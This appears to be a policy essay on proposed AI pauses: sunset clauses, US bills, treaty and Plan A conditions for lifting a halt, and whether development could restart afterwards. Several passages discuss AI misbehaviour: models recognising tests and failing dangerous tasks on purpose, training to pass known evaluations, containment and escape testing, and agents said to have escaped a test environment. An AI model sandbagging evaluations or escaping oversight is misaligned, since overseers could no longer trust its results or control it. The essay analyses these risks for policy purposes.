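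A general AI pause would probably be more like the assault weapons ban. AI companies would have a lot of money at stake, so they would lobby hard before every vote, and they would need only one house or the president to side with them. But a one-year pause that legislators attached to the annual budget could last much longer than a year.

### Time limits in AI bills

Some AI bills already contain sunset clauses. In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require outside audits of how the largest frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, covering companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Both provisions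 would end three years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed them.

Because the two provisions expire together, each side would lose something if Congress did nothing. Companies that wanted to keep states from regulating might agree to continue the audits in exchange. Congress would then be more likely to renew the audits than if they stood alone, though it could also renew one provision and drop the other.

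The best-known time limit in American AI politics came from opponents of regulation. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Its supporters included Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

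Senators rewrote the moratorium to fit the rules for budget bills, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. States would have had to comply to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money, and the sponsors renamed the measure a "temporary pause". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who worried about the effect on state child safety and privacy laws, negotiated a five-year version that exempted some of those laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

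Halving the term had not saved the measure. Its opponents cared about what could happen to children and consumers while the states could not act, and ten years was more than three times as long as ChatGPT had existed. Gersen predicted that, in its early years, interest groups would treat a ten-year law much like a permanent one. People who propose a long AI pause should expect AI companies to do the same, even if the law has a firm end date. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers tried again to block state AI laws that November.

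The bills that come closest to a real pause have no expiry date. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed certain laws. Among other things, those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of those laws expressly ended it.

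This is the opposite of a sunset clause, since opponents of the moratorium would have to win a vote to end it. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the demands, because no Congress can bind its successors. But a repeal would need the agreement of both houses and the president, or enough votes to override a veto.

In September 2026 Sanders introduced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until Congress established federal safety rules, according to the news site MeriTalk. A new agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

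Stan (2026) reported that month, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that other senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. An expiry date would matter more for this blocking power than for the audits in the House draft, because officials could use the power to stop new models altogether. The existing system of government review before release is not based on a statute, so Congress does not vote on whether to renew it.

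### Why many pause advocates reject a fixed date

Pause advocates object that an expiry date would end a pause whether or not the danger had passed. If Congress paused training for three years and researchers needed six to learn how to control the next generation of models, the pause could end halfway through their work. The 2025 statement on superintelligence avoided this problem by setting no date.

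The renewal arithmetic supports this objection. If a pause must be renewed every year and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, it has only a 59% chance of surviving the five renewals needed to last the full six years. With two three-year terms, it would need only one renewal and have a 90% chance of lasting that long. Frequent votes therefore protect against a permanent freeze but increase the risk that the pause will end too soon.

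The other objection is that developers could wait out the pause. A company that expected it to end in two years could keep buying chips and planning its next model while spending little on safety. Gersen described this problem for temporary laws in general. If such a law requires expensive changes and companies expect it to lapse, they may change less than they would under a permanent law. Legislators would then see few results and might wrongly conclude that the law had failed.

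How much a company would gain by waiting depends on how likely renewal is. If Congress seemed almost certain to extend the pause until companies could show progress on safety, companies would have a strong reason to do that work. If Congress seemed likely to let the pause lapse whatever companies did, waiting would make sense, but there would be little danger of a permanent freeze. A legislature could strengthen the incentive by saying in advance what evidence it would look for at each vote, although it would have to choose evidence that developers could produce.

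## What conditions could end a pause, and could they be met?

Several proposals would end a halt or slowdown when someone shows that it is safe to continue, rather than on a fixed date. Developers could plausibly meet some of these conditions within a few years. Others require a scientific consensus or an agreement between the United States and China, and could delay even a safe system for decades. Whether the restrictions would end depends largely on who has to agree to lift them and what happens if they don't agree.

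### Pausing only when a model looks dangerous

A conditional pause starts or ends depending on the result of a stated test. In 2023 an anonymous researcher at a major AI company, whose essay Scott Alexander discussed in Astral Codex Ten, wanted tests to decide both when a pause starts and when it ends. Development would continue until a model crossed a threshold of danger. Evaluators might, for example, divide a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help into subtasks. Once the model could do 80% of them with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

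This threshold leaves some margin, because a model that completed each of ten necessary steps 80% of the time would complete all ten only about 11% of the time.

The researcher thought a later pause would let people do safety work on more powerful models. It would also be easier to pass, since no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. And it might last longer, because the public would have clearer evidence of danger by then. For anyone who fears a freeze, that longer duration is a drawback. A conditional pause is less likely to start without good reason, but once a model has shown that it can spread by itself, officials will be reluctant to say the danger is over.

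The researcher left the details to regulators. Since the developer has to supply the evidence, a disagreement would prolong the pause until the regulator was satisfied. Supporters of an earlier halt objected instead that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments could not wait for a model to fail a test before starting to negotiate.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met or how to settle a dispute. Because the conditions are minimum requirements, a government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban.

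A consensus looks distant. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is too many doubters for a consensus by almost any definition. Scientists can change their minds quickly given good evidence, as biologists did about recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but those biologists could use mice to test for the dangers they feared most.

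Public support is easier to measure, though someone would have to choose the poll question. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports the organizers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Someone could agree with the statement and still favor building superintelligence later, once scientists were satisfied. But a government would still have to decide whether 51% counted as strong support, and what to do if support fell after work had begun.

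### A treaty that two governments control

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. In their commentary they suggest what might justify lifting it:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) with a years-long record of success
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
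- a cautious development project under global monitoring

They say the details are open to debate, and that world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability first.

The restrictions would begin when the treaty came into force, and countries would then have 120 days to move large clusters of chips into monitored facilities. The treaty would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not improve them much.

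An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve any amendment unanimously. A technical body under the council could exempt medical AI, safety tests or other work that its director considered safe, even above the cap, but either government could veto the exemption. In an emergency the director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. The veto would therefore make the rules hard to tighten or loosen, and a deadlock would leave them unchanged.

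The council could also admit more members, which would make agreement harder. If each member independently had a 60% chance of approving a change, two members would both approve it 36% of the time, and five would all approve it about 8% of the time.

A conference would review the treaty every three years, but only the council could amend it. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength, because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. A critic could reply that it also lets one government with other reasons to keep the halt block a change that good evidence supports.

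A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. So leaving would not let most countries resume AI development. If the United States or China left, the treaty would probably collapse. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, and that the United States withdrew from it in 2019.

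### Plan A's rising ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends this course but does not expect it to happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and put enormous numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment.

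Reaching human-level AI and going beyond it require different evidence. For human-level AI, safety would rest mainly on control. The systems would run in data centers while people and other AIs watched what they did. Developers would have to prove that the AIs could not escape, which teams of attackers could test repeatedly, but not that the AIs were trustworthy. Around 2040, once researchers were very certain that the AIs were fully aligned, governments would give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would need an even stricter standard. Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the aligned AIs said they needed that long.

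Before that point, though, he worries about going too slowly. If the two governments did nothing for fifty years, their agreement would probably collapse, as arms control treaties have. The AI Futures Project also assumes that each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Unlike the draft treaty, the plan therefore gives both governments a reason to keep raising the ceiling.

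If the parties to the deal disagreed about the next step, the ceiling would presumably stay where it was until one of them left the deal. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions, so it is weak evidence that real leaders would raise the ceiling on time.

### Rules for American companies

Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 proposals for the United States alone begin with a temporary pause. The government might, for example, require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. The pause would end when officials had rules ready for resuming, so its length would depend on the government's speed and not on evidence of safety. The American funding pause on pathogen research also ended once officials had rules ready. It lasted 38 months, though officials had hoped for less than twelve.

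One of the replacement rules divides up each company's computing power and doesn't require anyone to certify that a model is safe. At least 70% might go to running models for customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company would have to publish, leaving 5% for private work on better models. Auditors would check the shares, and the government would adjust them based on its measurements of how fast capabilities were growing.

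Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule is to limit existential risk to 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. This is more lenient than it sounds, because a steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year and 70% over ten. They admit that such judgments are subjective, which makes the rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. By December, Lifland argued against relying on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for now, and preferred caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

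Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November 2026. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself, and government would help set the pace of frontier development. Officials could block a model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk.

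The speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would end automatically unless a qualified agency extended it. An agency that kept extending it could create something like an indefinite pause on automated research, though people could still build new models with the help of older ones. The initial wait would have a small effect. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

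### Why approval is harder than halting

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", stopping all further progress, from "green-lighting", approving the next step once it is safe enough. To red-light, governments mainly have to find the chips and check that nobody is using them for forbidden work, but to green-light a new system, they have to understand it. Carlsmith thinks it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, for several countries to green-light systems together without sharing algorithms and other secrets. He also worries that a joint approval body would concentrate AI development and the power that comes with it.

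Governments could impose the halt first and work out approvals later, but Carlsmith warns that they might need an approval system quite soon if the halt could not hold for long. For critics who fear a freeze, the danger is that a halt that held well would remove the urgency, and governments might then never build the system.

The draft treaty contains detailed rules for finding and counting chips, but the conditions for lifting the halt are left to future leaders. It has an approval procedure for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data on site, without taking copies, and both would have to approve in writing. But developers could use only techniques from an approved list, and a safer kind of frontier AI might well depend on a new technique.

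*Plan A* deals with the problem of secrets by making all AI research public. Rivals could then examine one another's systems freely, but a hidden project with chips and no ideas could examine them too. Approval is easier within one country, because a company can show its secrets to a regulator without handing them to a foreign rival, as drug companies do with the FDA. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules for AI than about international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

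### Strong evidence and a dissenting minority

Suppose a company wants to build a system more capable than any before it. Smaller versions have passed every safety test, and researchers can explain most of what happens inside them. Seventeen of the twenty experts on a panel are satisfied. The other three suspect that the models behaved well because they recognized the tests.

| Rule | What the dissent does | Could the company proceed? |
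|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | The regulator can overrule it | Probably, if the regulator accepts less than proof |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Lets opponents deny that there is a consensus | Unclear, and the public must also agree |
| Draft treaty | Stops the project if it persuades either government | Only with an exemption or amendment from both |
| *Plan A*, human-level system | Matters little if containment is strong | Yes, if both governments raise the ceiling |
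| *Plan A*, superintelligence | Shows that researchers are not yet very certain | No |
| Stopgap pause | Nothing | Not until the government has rules for resuming |
| Fixed shares of computing power | Nothing | Yes, with the small share left for the purpose |
| 1% monthly risk limit | Depends on how officials combine the estimates | Unclear |
| Amodei's principles | May persuade the government to block the system | Probably, with a wait before the system can help build others |

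Whether a system meets the risk limit could depend on whether the panel uses the median or the mean of its experts' estimates, a choice that sounds purely technical. Suppose the seventeen satisfied experts each put the monthly risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and the three dissenters put it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, so the system passes easily, but the mean is about 1.6%, so it fails. A legislature that wrote "less than 1%" into law without specifying which to use would in effect let whoever ran the panel decide whether the system passed.

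Under the treaty, the company also couldn't collect the best evidence, because training the full system would be illegal. It could offer only results from smaller models, and the three dissenters could reasonably say that a larger one might behave differently. Under the conditional pause, regulators would have better evidence because they would judge a system that already existed, but if the three dissenters are right, that evidence may come too late.

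Under most of these rules, three experts out of twenty could not stop the project by themselves. They could under *Plan A*'s standard for superintelligence or a risk limit based on the mean estimate. They would also have more influence where a single government held a veto, especially if it already wanted the halt to continue.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. But he also feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents as badly aligned as those that escaped from OpenAI's test environment could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

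Amodei still rejects a pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. In his November essay, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so safely. That is a conditional pause of a kind, but Anthropic itself would decide whether the condition had been met.

Lifland thinks it will take many years to get the risk very low. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the work. He thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. Thomas Larsen, who also helped make *Plan A*, wants to spread development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and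 colleagues accept that even five years might cut the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for decades in case alignment proves very hard.

Part of this disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and research halves it every year. Two years of research would cut it to 5%, but getting it below 0.1% would take about eight. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about the first two years and with Lifland about the total. If research halved the risk only once every five years, two years would lower it only to about 15%, and reaching 0.1% would take almost forty. Nobody knows the real rate, so a fixed estimate of how long a pause should last is a guess.

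### Tests that are too vague or too easy

A vague test favors whoever benefits from the existing rule. If the law requires a "broad" scientific consensus before a pause can end, opponents of AI could keep the pause going for decades by pointing to scientists who disagree. If it bans only AI that poses an "unacceptable" risk, companies could stop a pause from ever starting by arguing that no particular risk is unacceptable.

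Long lists of conditions are also risky. Scher and colleagues mention about seven, counting the social problems that leaders might add. If each had an 80% chance of being met within thirty years, independently of the others, there would be only a 21% chance of meeting all seven. In practice they would not be independent, since governments that could cooperate on one problem would probably do better on the others. Even so, a safety breakthrough might not end a halt that also depended on solving unemployment.

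Conditions that are easy to get around could make a pause pointless. Developers could train a model to do well on a known list of questions without making it any safer. If a pause started only when a model completed a certain number of dangerous tasks, a model that could tell it was being tested might fail some on purpose. Companies could also plan around a short waiting period by finishing one model during the wait for the previous one.

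A usable test would have to state how much risk is acceptable, who decides whether a system meets that standard, and what happens if they miss their deadline. Of the proposals here, only the 1% limit puts a number on the risk, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. *Plan A*'s containment test is easier to carry out, because attackers can try to break a system out of its data center and report whether they succeeded. Passing would show only that the attackers had failed so far, which might be enough for human-level AI. But Alexander himself says the same safeguards would not hold a true superintelligence, and nobody has yet described a test for superintelligence that researchers would know how to run.

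## How hard would it be to restart AI development after a long stop?

If researchers met every condition for ending a halt, a government could give permission to resume in a day. Developers would also need chips, engineers and research they could still use, and somebody willing to pay for the work. AI development could therefore remain stopped after the halt had legally ended. In the 2010s, American utilities got licences for new reactors at six sites and built none of them.

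### The lost-momentum argument

In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause would destroy both the ability and the will to restart AI development. The argument starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers train larger models with more compute. If so, progress is driven by Moore's law, used here for the long-run fall in the price of computation, and by growth in investment, which depends on debt prices and market sentiment and is currently self-reinforcing.

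A pause would break that cycle. Investors scared off by the pause would be slow to return, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. So wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", the usual term for a collapse in AI funding.

wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate existential risk. People who agree should care a great deal about even a small chance that AI never restarts. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, launching after a pause carries 5%, and never launching is as bad as a catastrophe. The pause is still the better choice unless the chance of never restarting is above about 16%. If launching now carries only a 10% risk, the limit falls to about 5%.

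### From slow progress to none

The claim about investment is mostly right. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, much faster than hardware had improved. The argument leaves out gains from better algorithms, but some of those gains also depended on scale and would shrink without it.

The argument that a pause would become permanent is weak where it moves from slow progress to none. Suppose a company would have spent $10 billion on a training run before the pause, and investors will risk only $100 million afterwards. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, $100 million will buy as much compute after about 17 years as $10 billion once did. If better methods also cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 a year, the delay is about seven years. Many people alive today would die during delays that long,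 but AI would still arrive. For it never to arrive, Moore's law would also have to fail. wolajacy says that Moore's law depends on the general progress of civilization, so a wider decline could stop both Moore's law and AI development.

Investors have also returned to technology after heavy losses. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Internet use kept growing throughout, partly over cables that others bought cheaply from the bankrupt telecom companies that had laid them. A ban might deter investors more than a crash, though, because they would want some assurance that the government wouldn't impose another.

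Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, expects one to do much of the damage wolajacy describes but not to stop AI development permanently. In a reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critique of his work, he wrote that the industry's financial and corporate base probably would not survive a pause. Developers would take a heavy loss and put some of their compute to other uses. But because everyone would know that advanced AI was feasible in principle, he is confident that "lots of motivated actors" would look for other ways to build it. He fears a worse second attempt, perhaps led by a non-US government and less dependent on a chip supply chain that outsiders can monitor. The critique argues that a pause gives people time to improve the situation, so it should not be modeled as a fresh draw from the same set of possible futures.

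### Recovery from earlier AI winters

AI funding has collapsed twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had largely failed to deliver what researchers promised, and most British universities lost their support for it. The US military's research agency also cut its AI funding. Funding recovered in the early 1980s, when companies began to profit from expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In 1983, about ten years after the British cuts, Britain launched a £350 million computing programme that included AI, partly because the government was worried about foreign competition after Japan announced an ambitious AI computer project.

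The second collapse began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers failed, and the recovery was slower. Companies kept using some AI methods under other names, but neural networks, the basis of today's models, stayed out of fashion for most of the next 25 years. A few researchers kept working on them with little money, and two of these researchers published the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, in 1997. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and investment then rose sharply.

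This record suggests that AI can recover from a loss of funding, but that recovery can take decades. The recovery depended on small groups, who could keep working on the ideas because the research was legal, and on gamers, who paid for the chips. A pause that only capped large training runs would still allow the research and the chip purchases. A treaty like MIRI's draft, which also bans research into more capable AI, would stop the small groups' work.

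### Can an industry forget how to do something?

Some industries have lost skills during a long stop. From 1975 to 1989, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a classified material code-named Fogbank for nuclear warheads. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, the production line was gone, few records survived and most of the staff had left. Engineers followed the old process in a new plant, but the material did not work properly. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The first makers had never known this, and modern suppliers were removing the impurity. Production resumed around 2008, after delays and nearly $70 million of extra spending.

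AI developers have an advantage over the makers of Fogbank, because they can store code, data and trained models and copy them exactly. What engineers learn from running a huge cluster and dealing with its failures is harder to store, because they don't write all of it down. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024.

Still, AI companies have acquired this experience quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had a model close to the frontier. It did so by hiring people from established laboratories. That would be possible after a five-year pause but much harder after thirty years, when someone who is 35 today would be 65. The Fogbank engineers needed about eight years, even with a government determined to succeed. Lost know-how would therefore probably slow a restart but not prevent one.

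Chipmaking would be harder to recover than software, since it relies on thousands of specialised suppliers. But it would be at risk only if a halt closed the factories, which also make chips for phones, cars and existing AI models.

### Compute overhang

If hardware kept improving during a pause, the problem could instead be a sudden jump in AI progress when development resumed. The stock of unused hardware and ideas that builds up while development is stopped is called a compute overhang. The neural networks of 2012 benefited from one, because they combined methods mostly from the 1980s with much better chips and a huge collection of photographs from the web. Similarly, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the web's rapid spread to the computers that homes and offices already had, many of them connected to modems or networks.

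PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* quotes an estimate by Nora Belrose that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments lifted a pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

An overhang would make it much easier to restart. If hardware provided 16 times as much computing per dollar, a company could repeat its largest run from before the pause with a sixteenth of its old budget. The lost-momentum and overhang arguments therefore weaken each other, because the jump after the pause would be smaller if more investors had left, and their absence would matter less if hardware had improved more.

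But an overhang could also make governments afraid to let development restart. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argued that society would see the jump in capabilities coming and might "repeatedly double down on a pause". The danger would grow each year, so each extension would make the next one easier to justify. Carlsmith adds that there would be reason for caution even if the AI were safe, because people would have had no chance to adapt to years of progress arriving at once.

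Nobody knows how large the overhang would be. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that AI might develop one because compute would keep getting cheaper anyway, whereas most technologies don't because research on the technology itself is the bottleneck. *yams's Shortform* counters that the AI boom has itself sped up chip manufacture, and even prompted companies to build and reopen nuclear plants, so a pause would slow hardware progress too. Chips would probably still improve during a pause, but more slowly than if companies were competing to train larger models. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* plays down the overhang, arguing that AI systems that took over AI research could speed up progress far more than any stock of spare chips.

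PauseAI would prevent the overhang by also pausing improvements in the relevant hardware. This would make the end of a pause less frightening, but it would also stop the only kind of progress that wolajacy expects to continue during one. If a government froze both chips and training for twenty years, AI capabilities would not jump suddenly when the freeze ended, but there might be few companies able or willing to restart development.

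### Restarting in steps

A gradual restart could keep most of the benefit of better hardware without a sudden jump in the size of training runs. Suppose a ten-year pause leaves hardware 16 times better and companies have the same budgets as before. If the government repeals its cap on training runs, the next run can be 16 times as large as the last one. If it doubles the cap every year, and hardware keeps improving at the old rate, the cap will hold companies back for almost seven more years. Evaluators could study each doubling before the next, and investors and suppliers would have time to return.

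If the government raised the cap on compute by only 10% a year, hardware would improve faster than the cap rose, and the gap between what companies were allowed to build and what they could afford to build would grow. Barnett thought that unpausing "only very slowly" would have much the same effect as an indefinite moratorium. The cap also wouldn't account for better algorithms discovered during the pause, so officials would have to start with a lower cap or make the first increases smaller. Unless the increases were automatic, each one would give opponents another chance to stop the process.

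Waiting periods could also slow a restart. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in AI research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that keeping this commitment throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and they value the wait partly as practice.

### What different pauses would leave in place

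Most proposals would leave much of the industry running. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that systems already on the market would have stayed in use during the six-month pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop only the work related to a dangerous capability found in testing, and resume once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

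Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause by one company that would preserve even more. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, but would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It would still have its engineers and customers, and would start training again if other companies did not pause too.

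| Design | Existing models | Safety research | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause of 2023 | Stay in use | Continues | Production continues |
| Irving's company pause | Stay in use | Gains staff | Production continues |
| PauseAI's ban | Nearly all stay legal | Continues on permitted models | Some improvements stop |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stay in use | Continues within limits | Production continues under monitoring |
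| Sanders's data center moratorium | Stay in use | Continues | Makers lose many customers |

The Sanders bill would probably hurt chipmakers most in the short run. Besides halting new data centers, it would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary from the senator's website that a commenter quoted under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. But it would not forbid training in existing data centers, so engineers could keep their skills.

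The ability to restart would depend most on keeping existing models in use, because that would give companies an income and a reason to maintain their data centers. Their share prices would still fall, because investors have paid for the prospect of much better models. Safety researchers would benefit too. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on, and much of their work was theory. In a pause that began now, they could keep studying today's models, though they might eventually run out of useful things to learn from them.

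### Would later generations want to?

Katja Grace thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and that "forever is a long time". She finds the opposite view so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something, and compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also objects to the assumption that people today are so much more capable of acting than their successors that they should make huge sacrifices to keep the decision for themselves.

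The evidence suggests that people could restart AI development after a long pause. They would know that advanced AI was possible, which nobody knew during the earlier AI winters. They would probably still be using old models every day, and they would have cheaper hardware and know more about the risks. They could also correct a pause that had gone on too long, unlike an extinction.

People may not return to a technology even if they remember it. No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972, mainly because governments did not want to pay for it. Advanced AI would be far more useful than a Moon landing, so the will to restart should be much stronger. The harder case is a society that had grown up without advanced AI and was content. Grace's argument implies that such a society could choose not to restart, but wolajacy would call that choice a disaster. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement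 because it is about who should decide.

The main campaigners for a pause say they want AI development to resume eventually, under strict conditions. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Elsewhere PauseAI says that development should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". This is a much higher standard, and Barnett doubted that developers could meet it within decades. Holly Elmore, who founded the separate organization PauseAI US, has called for an indefinite pause until developers can show that frontier AI is safe. Under these proposals, developers would be more likely to have trouble getting permission to restart than recovering lost skills.

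MIRI also wants the halt to be temporary. Its leaders have called never building advanced AI a catastrophe, but they expect to need a long time, and Yudkowsky has suggested using that time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups such plans as a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". He includes a version in which people would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely, and supporters of that version may not want a restart.

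If the pause lasted for decades, most of the people who restarted AI development would never have trained a frontier model. Good records would help them a great deal. But those records would also help anyone trying to break the ban, so a government serious about enforcing it might prefer to lock the records away or destroy them.
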